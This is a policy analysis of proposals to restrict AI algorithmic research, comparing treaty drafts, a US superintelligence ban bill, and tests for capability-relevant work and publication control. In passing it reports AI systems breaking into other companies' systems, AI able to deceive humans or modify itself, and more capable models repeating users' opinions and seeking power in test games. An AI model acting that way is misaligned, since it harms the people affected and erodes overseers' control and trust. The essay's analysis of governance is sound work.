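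The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The exemption ends where the work advances general cognitive abilities. For example, a hospital's researchers could build a better tumour detector, but if they found a training technique that also made general-purpose models far cheaper to train, the exemption would not cover further work on the technique. Article IX would have each government set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of this kind.

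The Research Controls division could change all these boundaries as circumstances changed or when researchers, organisations or governments asked it to. Scher and colleagues compare its role to that of the US agency that decides from day to day which nuclear information is secret. They suggest the division might later need to restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, or on approaches other than machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody can list in advance the algorithms that people will invent. But a researcher could begin a legal project and see it prohibited before finishing it.

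### Small gains and dramatic ones

The wording of Article VIII is narrower than the argument for it. Much of the steady progress that worries Scher and colleagues could come from improvements too small to call dramatic. Ten improvements of 1.3× each would multiply to almost 14× if they did not interfere with one another. If the division judged each project separately and read "dramatically" literally, it could approve all ten.

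In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a much broader rule, saying that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in how models use compute at inference. The article's list mentions only training methods, so inference research would be restricted only if it met the general test of materially advancing AI towards superintelligence. The Research Controls division would have to choose between the narrow reading and the broad one. The narrow reading would restrict far fewer researchers, but it might hardly slow the progress that makes the cap less effective.

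### How the ban fits the training thresholds

Article VIII is needed mostly for training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, which the draft's training rules don't cover. The experiments that produced the transformer took 250 times less compute than that, so under the training rules alone, researchers could make an equally important discovery without telling anyone.

The rules for training runs between $10^{22}$ FLOP and the ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP would help enforce the research ban. These runs would need approval, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

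The whitelist of algorithms allowed in large runs would be useful even if research continued unrestricted. In the earlier example, the cap fails after 4.2 years of threefold progress because legal runs can use the latest algorithms. If inspectors could keep new methods out of monitored runs, the cap would probably fail first through a secret 16-chip cluster, after 5.7 years. The whitelist would therefore make the cap last a year and a half longer.

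The research ban itself would have to slow the discovery of methods that a secret project could use. If it halved the exponential rate of progress, the 16-chip cluster would become sufficient after about 11 years instead of 5.7. A legal run using the latest methods would become sufficient after 8.4 years, the same gain in time as lowering the cap a hundredfold. So even a ban that let much research continue could make a large difference, provided that AI systems did not speed up that research.

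The ban would not reverse algorithmic progress made before it took effect, so the thresholds would leave less margin than when the draft was written. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 and 5 × $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, not far above the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP would be more capable than models trained with the same compute in 2025, potentially by a lot. Negotiators would have to reset the thresholds to account for the algorithms available by then.

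### The defence of a "bad idea"

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They say the ban is necessary in practice because AI could otherwise keep advancing through better algorithms. But governments could also respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute cap.

The stronger part of the defence is that repeatedly lowering the cap would eventually mean monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Given the choice, most people would probably rather monitor that group than everyone who owns a powerful computer.

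That choice may be five to ten years away, based on the earlier example of a gaming computer. A government planning a five-year pause could therefore manage without a research ban, unless progress was fast or jumped suddenly. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for a halt of decades. Their case for restricting research depends on their case for a halt that long.

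They also respond to the objection that tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that such governments could abuse it, and suggest limiting the authorities' powers and requiring transparency. But they consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to others, since a government could misuse a register of AI researchers whether or not superintelligence was close.

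Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with restrictions on funding and publication instead of a complete ban, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Rules on funding and publication would mostly affect universities, though.

### The book's broader treaty

Much of Article VIII also appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers call it an illustration and say they are not experts in international law. The November draft is narrower in several ways.

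The most important change concerns efficiency. The book's treaty restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. These methods include network designs, training procedures and the selection and generation of data. The gain need not be significant or dramatic, so all ten of the 1.3× improvements would count. This wording fits the argument about steady progress much better, but it would also restrict a company that only wanted to reduce its electricity bill. It does not cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better ways of writing prompts.

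The book's treaty also has a separate category for AI research outside machine learning. It defines AI as software that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things. Taken literally, this definition would restrict a university group's research on rule-based software for scheduling trains, and its government would at least have to monitor the work. The November draft restricts research outside machine learning only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence. The book's treaty also restricts all research on distributed training and on training methods for consumer hardware, whereas the November draft covers distributed methods only if they would make it possible to build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

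The November draft added the exemption for specific applications. The book's treaty has no such exemption in its article on research, although its international agency could permit particular training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A researcher might therefore get permission to train a medical model but still need separate clearance to improve the training method. Scher and colleagues also dropped a provision for monitoring researchers' whereabouts and kept only the monitoring of their employment.

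The two drafts let different countries change which research is restricted. In the November draft, the Research Controls division belongs to a technical body under an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* provides for a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. That treaty's definition of restricted research is one of its most intrusive definitions and also one of the easiest to change. In an emergency, the head of the agency could change it immediately for up to 30 days, and the council could then keep the change in place by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members are a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Amending the main text of the treaty would require every member country to accept the amendment.

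The book's treaty sets a stricter limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for training after the initial stage. Anyone planning a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to submit all the training code in advance, which would give inspectors a good chance of noticing a new method. But the applicant could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, so an overworked agency might let new methods through unexamined.

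### The US bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US-only bill. It would permanently prohibit building or deploying a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would also immediately pause work on advanced systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

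These provisions apply to AI systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, refers to developing and deploying AI but never mentions research. The reasons they give also concern systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems.

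But development can include research. A company that tested a new training method on a small model would probably be acting legally, because the experiment would use far fewer than $10^{25}$ operations and the model would not be superintelligent. Its legality is less clear if the company was looking for a way to match a paused system with slightly less compute than the limit. Sanders and Casar's summary includes penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, and a prosecutor might argue that the project was such an attempt. A court would have to decide whether finding a more efficient algorithm to stay under the limit counted as circumvention.

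Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to submit plans to a new department before they begin development and obtain approval before they release a system. If the department's rules required those plans to cover small experiments, it could supervise algorithmic research without a separate research ban.

If the pause's compute cap stayed fixed, it would become less effective as algorithms improved. If a dangerous system took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, a run just under $10^{25}$ FLOP would be enough after 2.1 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, or after one year if it rose tenfold. Building superintelligence would still be illegal however little compute it took, but the authorities would have to recognise such a system before they could act. Because the pause is meant to be temporary, its erosion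 would matter most if the department took years to set up.

The definitions could restrict some research indirectly. Sanders and Casar's first summary included systems that could "easily be modified" to reach human-level performance. Under that wording, someone who discovered an easy way to improve an existing model could make the original model illegal, even if its owner had done nothing. The first summary also covered systems that match human performance. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by the time the bill came out, a system had to exceed human ability. Human-level AI would therefore no longer fall under that part of the permanent ban.

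Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes a weaker rule, under which the authorities would watch for self-modification as a warning sign. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the banned traits. If so, the provision could restrict ordinary research on current models far more than the $10^{25}$ limit would.

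Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, opposed the proposal the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but objected to a permanent ban by one country alone. He seems to have thought the ban extended to research. According to Cappelletti, the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

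### Proposals that leave research free

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, but a call to prohibit superintelligence does not settle which research would be legal. Andrea Miotti leads the campaign group ControlAI and co-authored the 2023 treaty draft, which pursued a similar aim without restricting algorithmic research.

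Al Ramiah and colleagues also left research unrestricted, because chips are easier to control. Davidson would limit hardware but leave research free because he wants capability to grow slowly through better software.

Sanders had already proposed a limit on hardware alone. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Researchers could presumably keep improving algorithms on the chips already installed.

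All these proposals avoid having to define forbidden research, but they need either an authority that can keep lowering the cap or a willingness to let AI become more capable. Davidson openly accepts that AI would become more capable. The 2023 draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan depend on an authority lowering the cap, so they would work only as long as the lower thresholds remained enforceable.

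### Penalties and exemptions compared

Both treaty drafts leave the punishment of individuals to national governments, which would have to make it proportionate and severe enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

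Under the book's treaty, a country that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the surrender of its AI hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage or attack its facilities. Illegal research could justify this only if there was credible evidence that it was aimed at building or deploying superintelligence. The treaty presumes that aim for unauthorised AI development above the training limits but not for research, so an attack on a secret laboratory testing better algorithms on small models would be much harder to justify.

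The US bill's penalties are more specific. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk says would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research restricted | Work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or weaken verification, including on chips | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, all distributed training, AI outside machine learning, better chips | No explicit category in the sponsors' summary; depends on the meaning of "development" and "circumvent" |
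| Who decides | Research Controls division, under a council that starts with the US and China | Research Controls division, under a 15-country council | New federal department, and the courts |
| Exempt | Specific applications that do not advance general abilities | No general exemption for applications | Systems below $10^{25}$ operations are exempt from the pause, but not from the permanent ban |
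| Penalty for individuals | Set by each country | Set by each country | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Penalty for countries or companies | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt development | Loss of hardware, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Forced dissolution of the company |

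## Deciding which research counts as capability-relevant

Anyone enforcing a research restriction needs a test for which projects it covers, preferably one they can apply before the projects start. Officials could judge a project by its purpose, its topic, its measured effect, the generality of the AI system it concerns, or the compute it uses. They could also restrict everything except approved methods. Each test would stop some harmless work and miss some work that weakens a compute cap, largely because researchers often don't know how useful a method is until someone has used it in a large training run.

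### Six tests and their errors

Under a purpose test, researchers state what they are trying to achieve, and officials restrict work that aims to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials can apply this test before any work begins. But it misses useful methods that people develop for other reasons, as well as researchers who lie about their aims. It also stops ambitious projects that would have come to nothing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which proposes risk levels for research that trains AI to deceive, rejects intent as a criterion because researchers may misdescribe their aims and even honest aims don't reliably predict consequences. It instead proposes rating each project on five ethical dimensions and letting the highest rating decide the safeguards.

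Even honest researchers may not mention how others could misuse their work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that only 57% acknowledged the potential for misuse. If many researchers omit such an obvious danger, their declarations would be a poor way to find training methods that threaten a compute cap.

A topic list is more predictable because officials publish the restricted subjects, such as network designs or training procedures, and researchers can look up whether theirs is included. But the right breadth for each entry is hard to choose. "Network designs" would cover the next design as important as the transformer, along with many that nobody will ever use. A narrower entry would describe the methods that mattered in the past and could miss the next important one.

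The measured-effect test comes closest to the reason for having a restriction. Officials would restrict a method if its compute-equivalent gain exceeded a set figure. Since the gain can change with the size of the run, Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ FLOP to match the old method at $C$ FLOP. The legal rule would then be to restrict a method if

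$$f(C_0) \ge G$$

where $C_0$ is the size of the test run and $G$ is the legal limit. The law would also have to name the old method and the performance that both must reach. These choices can decide the outcome. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching one level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one. With $G = 10$, the transformer would be legal by one measurement and illegal by the other.

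Judging improvements one at a time causes errors too. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×, so an authority that multiplied the separate figures would overestimate the danger. An authority could also underestimate the danger if developers combined many improvements that were each too small to reach the limit.

A generality test would restrict work on general-purpose systems and leave applications such as medical diagnosis alone. This would protect much of the research that the public values most. But the test would miss a powerful training method that was developed for a narrow task and also works for general-purpose systems. It would also catch harmless work on general-purpose models, such as training a chatbot to flatter its users less.

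Compute is easier to check because the authority already counts FLOP, but an experiment's compute is a poor guide to the importance of its result. In Barnett's catalogue, the experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers, took about 15 times as much compute as those for the transformer itself. The experiments for byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces for a model to read, took $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or about six hours on one H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed. A limit low enough to cover the byte-pair encoding experiments would also cover ordinary student projects.

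Allowing only approved methods shifts the burden of proof to the developer. MIRI's draft applies this rule to monitored runs, with American and Chinese inspectors on site to check the code. The inspectors would not have to guess which research will matter, because a new method could not enter a monitored run until someone had examined it. But the rule would hold back safer methods along with dangerous ones, and it would miss discoveries made in runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, which need no approval. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a new mixture of training data, or a different setting for an old procedure, counts as a new method.

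### Nine cases

This comparison assumes the tests take these forms. The topic list covers network designs, training procedures and training data. The effect test restricts methods that cut training FLOP at least threefold, and the compute test restricts projects that use more than $10^{20}$ FLOP, or about three days on one H100. "Caught" means the test would restrict the work, except in the last column, where it means developers could not use the result in a monitored run without approval.

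| Case | Weakens a cap? | Purpose | Topic | Effect | Generality | Compute | Approved methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, published in 2017 for translation | Yes | Free | Caught | Caught | Free | Free | Caught |
| FlashAttention: same mathematics, faster execution | Yes, on hidden chips | Caught | Unclear | Free | Caught | Caught | Unclear |
| Low-precision arithmetic: fewer digits per number | Yes, on hidden chips | Caught | Unclear | Free | Caught | Varies | Caught |
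| Data filtering: removing poor training text | Yes | Depends on the filter | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Varies | Caught |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Partly | Free | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Varies | Caught |
| Interpretability: studying how a model works inside | Rarely | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Varies | Free |
| Capability evaluations: testing what a model can do | No | Free | Free | Free | Caught | Varies | Free |
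| Protein-structure model: predicting a protein's shape | Rarely | Free | Caught | Free | Free | Varies | Caught, unless exempt |
| Proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Not at present | Free | Free | Free | Free | Unclear | Free |

A lawyer could contest several of these verdicts. The topic list performs well, but anyone who writes such a list today knows which topics turned out to matter, and someone writing one in 2016 would not have known.

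The effect test would miss much of the benefit of FlashAttention and low-precision arithmetic if it measured only FLOP. FlashAttention gives the same mathematical result as the method it replaced but saves time by moving less data around inside the chip. A legal run under a FLOP cap would finish sooner without producing a more capable model, but a hidden 16-chip cluster could do more training in a year. Lower precision has a similar effect, because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same run would take about two weeks. The test would therefore also have to measure how much time a method saves on a given chip.

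Data filtering is also hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data selection at 3× or less but call the estimate highly uncertain, so the true gain could fall on either side of a threefold limit. The purpose test doesn't help much, because a program that removes instructions for making weapons from the training text works much like one that removes badly written pages, and the same researchers could easily build both.

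MIRI's draft would let the authority exempt training runs for medical technology, which could cover the protein model. As with the hospital's tumour detector, the exemption would have to exclude any new network design that worked just as well for language.

### The matrix multiplication proof

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), so a faster way to do this looks like an obvious candidate for restriction. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications for two $n \times n$ matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4. In November it released a proof that no method can go lower. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI has formalised the result for the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer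 checks every step.

Matrices in large language models often have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. At $n = 10{,}000$, $n^3$ is a trillion and $n^{9/4}$ is a billion. A thousandfold saving would equal more than six years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate. But the exponent describes only how the cost grows with $n$. The full cost is $K n^{9/4}$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the method, so the new method is faster only if

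$$K n^{9/4} < n^3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K < n^{3/4}$$

At $n = 10{,}000$, $K$ would have to be below 1,000. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to 9/4, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. It has no practical use at the sizes that AI training needs. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) also reports that the result does not directly speed up existing chips. An official who judged the proof by its headline would have restricted mathematics that does not undermine the compute limit.

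A future result could be more useful. OpenAI's November paper proves that multiplying two $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ matrices takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. The ordinary method uses 2,000 times as many, and the proof doesn't rule out a practical method that needs a number between the two.

Older theory in this field did eventually lead to faster software, but the gains were slow to arrive and modest. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with an exponent of about 2.81. In theory, it takes fewer operations than the standard method from $n = 16$ upwards. According to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025), earlier versions for ordinary processors and graphics chips were faster only above matrix sizes that ranged from 896 to 20,000, because the method moves more data. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, reduced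 that overhead and chose the best method for each matrix shape. Their software beat standard libraries by about 8% to 18% on language-model workloads. *Changing Base Without Losing Pace* (2025) describes a network layer that borrows Strassen's idea without the exact arithmetic. The layer encodes small blocks of numbers, multiplies them and decodes the result, much as his method does, but it learns the encoding during training.

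No official in 1969 could have known which theorem would later help run language models, and a gain of less than 1.2× would not have justified restricting algebra research for half a century. A better approach is to leave theory unrestricted and apply the test when someone turns it into working AI software. This would still miss a theorem that anyone could implement in an afternoon.

### Effects that appear only after the work

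MIRI's draft restricts research that "would" advance AI towards superintelligence, so officials would have to predict results. The transformer shows how hard that is. Its inventors were working on translation, and most of its benefit appeared years later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an LSTM was about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels. Even a perfect measurement in 2017 would have understated the 2023 advantage by more than a factor of four.

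Important discoveries are rare, so even good reviewers would mostly stop harmless work. Suppose one project in 1,000 leads to a gain of 3× or more, and reviewers recognise 80% of those projects in advance but wrongly flag 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 projects, they would stop 8 of the 10 important ones and about 500 harmless ones. These rates are invented, and real reviewers could do much worse, since nobody has shown that experts can recognise 80% of major advances from a research proposal.

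Officials could wait for the first results before deciding whether a project is capability-relevant. They would make fewer mistakes, but by then the researchers would know the method. A rule requiring researchers to report accidental discoveries would help if they recognised what they had found, but those who saw a modest improvement in a small model might reasonably think there was nothing to report.

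### Small tests and large runs

Suppose an inspector tests a method at $10^{18}$ FLOP and measures a gain of 1.2×, well below a threefold limit. If the gain grew by half with every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 14× at $10^{24}$ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft. The opposite error is common too, since many methods that look good in small models disappoint in large ones. A single small test could lead the authority to allow a method as important as the transformer, or to forbid one that would have been little use in large models.

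Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older method is used for comparison. A transformer's gain over an LSTM keeps growing as training runs get larger, but the same design shows no gain over last year's transformer. If the law always used an old reference, developers could exceed the limit just by training a larger model. If officials updated the reference every year, the count would restart each time, and small gains could add up without ever reaching the limit.

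The authority could test each method at several sizes to see whether its gain grows with size, then extrapolate to larger runs. Such extrapolations can be uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions, their highest estimate of total progress was more than 70 times their lowest. To be more confident, the authority would have to test promising methods in runs close to the cap. It would then know more about efficient training than any company, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

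### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers can use this method to make a model refuse dangerous requests. It also makes the model better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Because one training procedure can serve both purposes, regulators can't use a project's topic or stated aim to separate safety research from capability research.

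*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how often safety and capability overlap. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated the correlation between that score and the models' rankings on various safety tests. It counted a correlation below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, and 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge. It was negative for two measures of behaviour. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them (−66.8%) and behaved worse in text-based games that tempt players to seek power and cause harm (−49.9%).

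The name of a research field did not predict how closely its tests correlated with capability. For example, one standard measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another had 20.1%. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would be separate from capability, and they advise researchers to measure this rather than rely on argument.

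These figures do not show that safety research makes AI more capable. They compare finished models, so a high correlation may only mean that more capable models score higher on almost any test. To restrict research, an authority needs to know whether a particular method raises capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) addresses this more directly by asking safety researchers to check whether their method also improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. An authority could require that check, but it would again be measuring the effect after the work was done.

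*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, from safety research, which must show what nobody can make it do. This distinction works for tests for dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether a training method counts as capability-relevant. A technique that stops a model from making serious mistakes under pressure might support a safety claim and also make the model much more useful.

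Ending a pause may require some of this research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once safety researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Yet Article VIII has no separate exemption for safety research. If officials read it broadly, they could block the work needed to end the pause. If they exempted anything with "safety" in its title, companies would soon rename their projects to qualify.

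A partial solution is to exempt research that doesn't change models, such as studying the internals of existing models or testing their behaviour. The findings could still help developers, and a good test gives them a target to train towards. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was meant for research on supervising very capable AI, but it had a 77.7% correlation with general capability, and developers can use it to measure progress. But the authority also needs such tests to notice when its cap has become too loose. New training methods for safety would need individual approval because they are the most likely to raise capability.

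### Leaving the boundary to a deciding body

Defenders of a restriction can reply that many laws have vague boundaries, and that an office or a court settles the doubtful cases. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that governments already forbid some research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, made new information on listed nuclear topics secret by default until officials released it, so they did not have to foresee every discovery.

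Governments have worked with imprecise boundaries in these precedents, but that doesn't show this one would be manageable, and Scher warns against treating them as proof that it would be easy. Scher notes that nuclear weapons have a clearly dangerous purpose, whereas the same increase in capability makes AI both more useful and more dangerous. Scher and colleagues praise numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty, for avoiding disputes over wording. A limit on compute-equivalent gain would look equally precise, but officials would have to agree on how to measure it.

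The body deciding which research to restrict would first need a rule for doubtful cases. If all research were restricted until someone cleared it, as with nuclear secrets, much ordinary computer science would stop. The body could instead leave theory and the study of existing models unrestricted by default, and restrict new training methods for general-purpose models until it had reviewed them.

The body would also need enough experts. If researchers submitted 10,000 projects a year and each took an expert two days to review, it would need about 90 full-time reviewers. They would have to understand the latest methods, so many would come from the small group of people whose work the agreement restricts. Slow rulings would effectively ban research by students and small companies, who can't wait a year for permission.

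The body should publish its reasons so that its decisions are predictable, and because courts may refuse to enforce a rule that people cannot understand. But if it publishes a ruling that a certain method is illegal because it cuts training compute fivefold, anyone running a secret project learns what to try. The body could publish general principles and keep the details confidential, but researchers would then be less certain of the boundary. They would also need a way to appeal, especially in an international body, where one government might vote to restrict whatever a rival's companies do best.

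The authority should be stricter when the margin between the cap and the danger level is small, because it can lift a mistaken ban later but cannot make people forget a method. With the hundredfold margin used earlier, wrongly allowing a method with a gain of 3× would shorten the time the cap stays effective by about a year at the historical rate of progress. The authority could make a few such mistakes without defeating the cap, so it could leave most research unrestricted. Wrongly allowing a method with a gain of 100× would use up the whole margin, and the cap would fail at once.

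## Controlling publication, or publishing everything

Governments that did not want to ban algorithmic research could still control who learns the results. They could keep new methods secret, so that efficiency gains take longer to reach the small clusters that inspectors are least likely to find. Or they could make all frontier research public, so that everyone could see a dangerous method and governments could agree not to use it. Secrecy would probably delay the failure of a compute cap by months, or by a few years if the secrecy were very strict. Publishing everything would help a cap only if governments acted on what they saw.

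### How publication control would work

The most direct rule would make researchers submit papers, code and talks to a government office before releasing them. Reviewers would assess whether someone with a small cluster could use the method to train a more capable model. They could then approve the work for release, ask for cuts or keep it secret. This is easier than judging a project before it starts, because the results already exist, but reviewers could still underestimate a method tested only in small models.

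The office would have to review models as well as papers. If a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can study them and work out some of the methods behind the model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, their study for the research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect their training methods.

Conferences and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) could help by accepting only papers that the office had cleared. Most academics would comply because their careers depend on these outlets, but the rule would not affect someone who posted code anonymously.

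Under US export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in California. If the government added training methods to the list of controlled technologies, companies would need a licence to discuss them with many of their own employees. But the current rules don't apply to published information, and they exempt most university research intended for publication. Unless the government removed those exemptions, a company could avoid needing a licence by publishing the method.

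A narrower tool is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. These orders would rarely affect the leading AI companies, because a company that treats its training methods as trade secrets doesn't apply for patents on them. Any US rule that stops people from publishing would also face constitutional limits.

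### What a delay is worth

Suppose that new methods reach an unmonitored cluster $L$ years after the leading laboratories discover them. The cluster's owner is then always $L$ years behind, and the time until the cluster can produce a dangerous system becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln(C^*/C)}{\ln g} + L$$

In the earlier example, a 16-chip cluster becomes sufficient after 5.7 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and everyone learns of each improvement at once. If they learn of each improvement eight months late, this rises to 6.3 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same delay extends the time from 2.7 years to 3.4. The delay keeps the cap effective for eight more months in both cases, whereas a research ban that halved the exponential rate of progress would double the time.

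Publication control does not restrict progress inside the laboratories that keep working. They can immediately use their own discoveries in legal runs. In the threefold example, the cap therefore still fails after 4.2 years unless governments also impose something like the whitelist in MIRI's draft agreement.

Secrecy might slow the laboratories a little, because they could no longer build on one another's work. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. If secrecy reduced progress from 3× to 2.5× a year, the 16-chip cluster would need another 1.1 years, which is more than the eight-month delay achieves. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

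A ban on publishing could also hide progress from the authority that sets the cap. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies might plausibly want to keep quiet about very rapid progress by AI systems doing AI research, although leaks become more likely as more people know. A ban would give those companies a legal excuse for saying nothing. Governments would therefore need full access to whatever the companies kept from the public.

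### How fast secrets spread anyway

The leading American laboratories became secretive without any law requiring it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design, training compute and training method. In September 2024 the company released its first reasoning model, o1, again without explaining the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, along with a paper describing the training. Within weeks, university researchers had reproduced parts of the method in small models.

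OpenAI's secrecy gave it a lead of only four months over a capable competitor. The university groups learned the method from DeepSeek's paper, so a rule that also bound DeepSeek might have kept the method from these groups for much longer. Publication control would therefore need China's participation. Chinese laboratories have published some of the most detailed accounts of how to train a large model, and DeepSeek's reports were among the main sources for Barnett's catalogue of innovations.

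A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that American models are perhaps eight months ahead of Chinese ones in quality. This is only a rough guide to how fast methods spread. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, so their algorithms may be less than eight months behind. But they can also learn from the outputs of American models without knowing how those models were trained, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models suggest.

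A company can keep a trained model on a few guarded servers, but its training methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. A RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways for an adversary to obtain such methods. The experts consulted for the study thought that human routes, such as spying or a careless remark at a conference, were highly feasible for every class of adversary considered. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that a spy could learn a lab's methods just by going to a San Francisco party or looking through an office window. This claim is anecdotal and Aschenbrenner was arguing for tighter security, but it is consistent with the RAND findings.

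Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are close to what careful companies already do. The highest two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Companies might need government help to do this. Restricting publication would therefore slow down people who learn methods from papers, but keeping those methods from a determined state would require controlling much of the researchers' working lives.

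### Plan A's open data centres

The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms leak. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to its scenario, calls the strictest level of secrecy for algorithms "incredibly difficult". The project would rather prevent dangerous methods from being developed than try to hide them.

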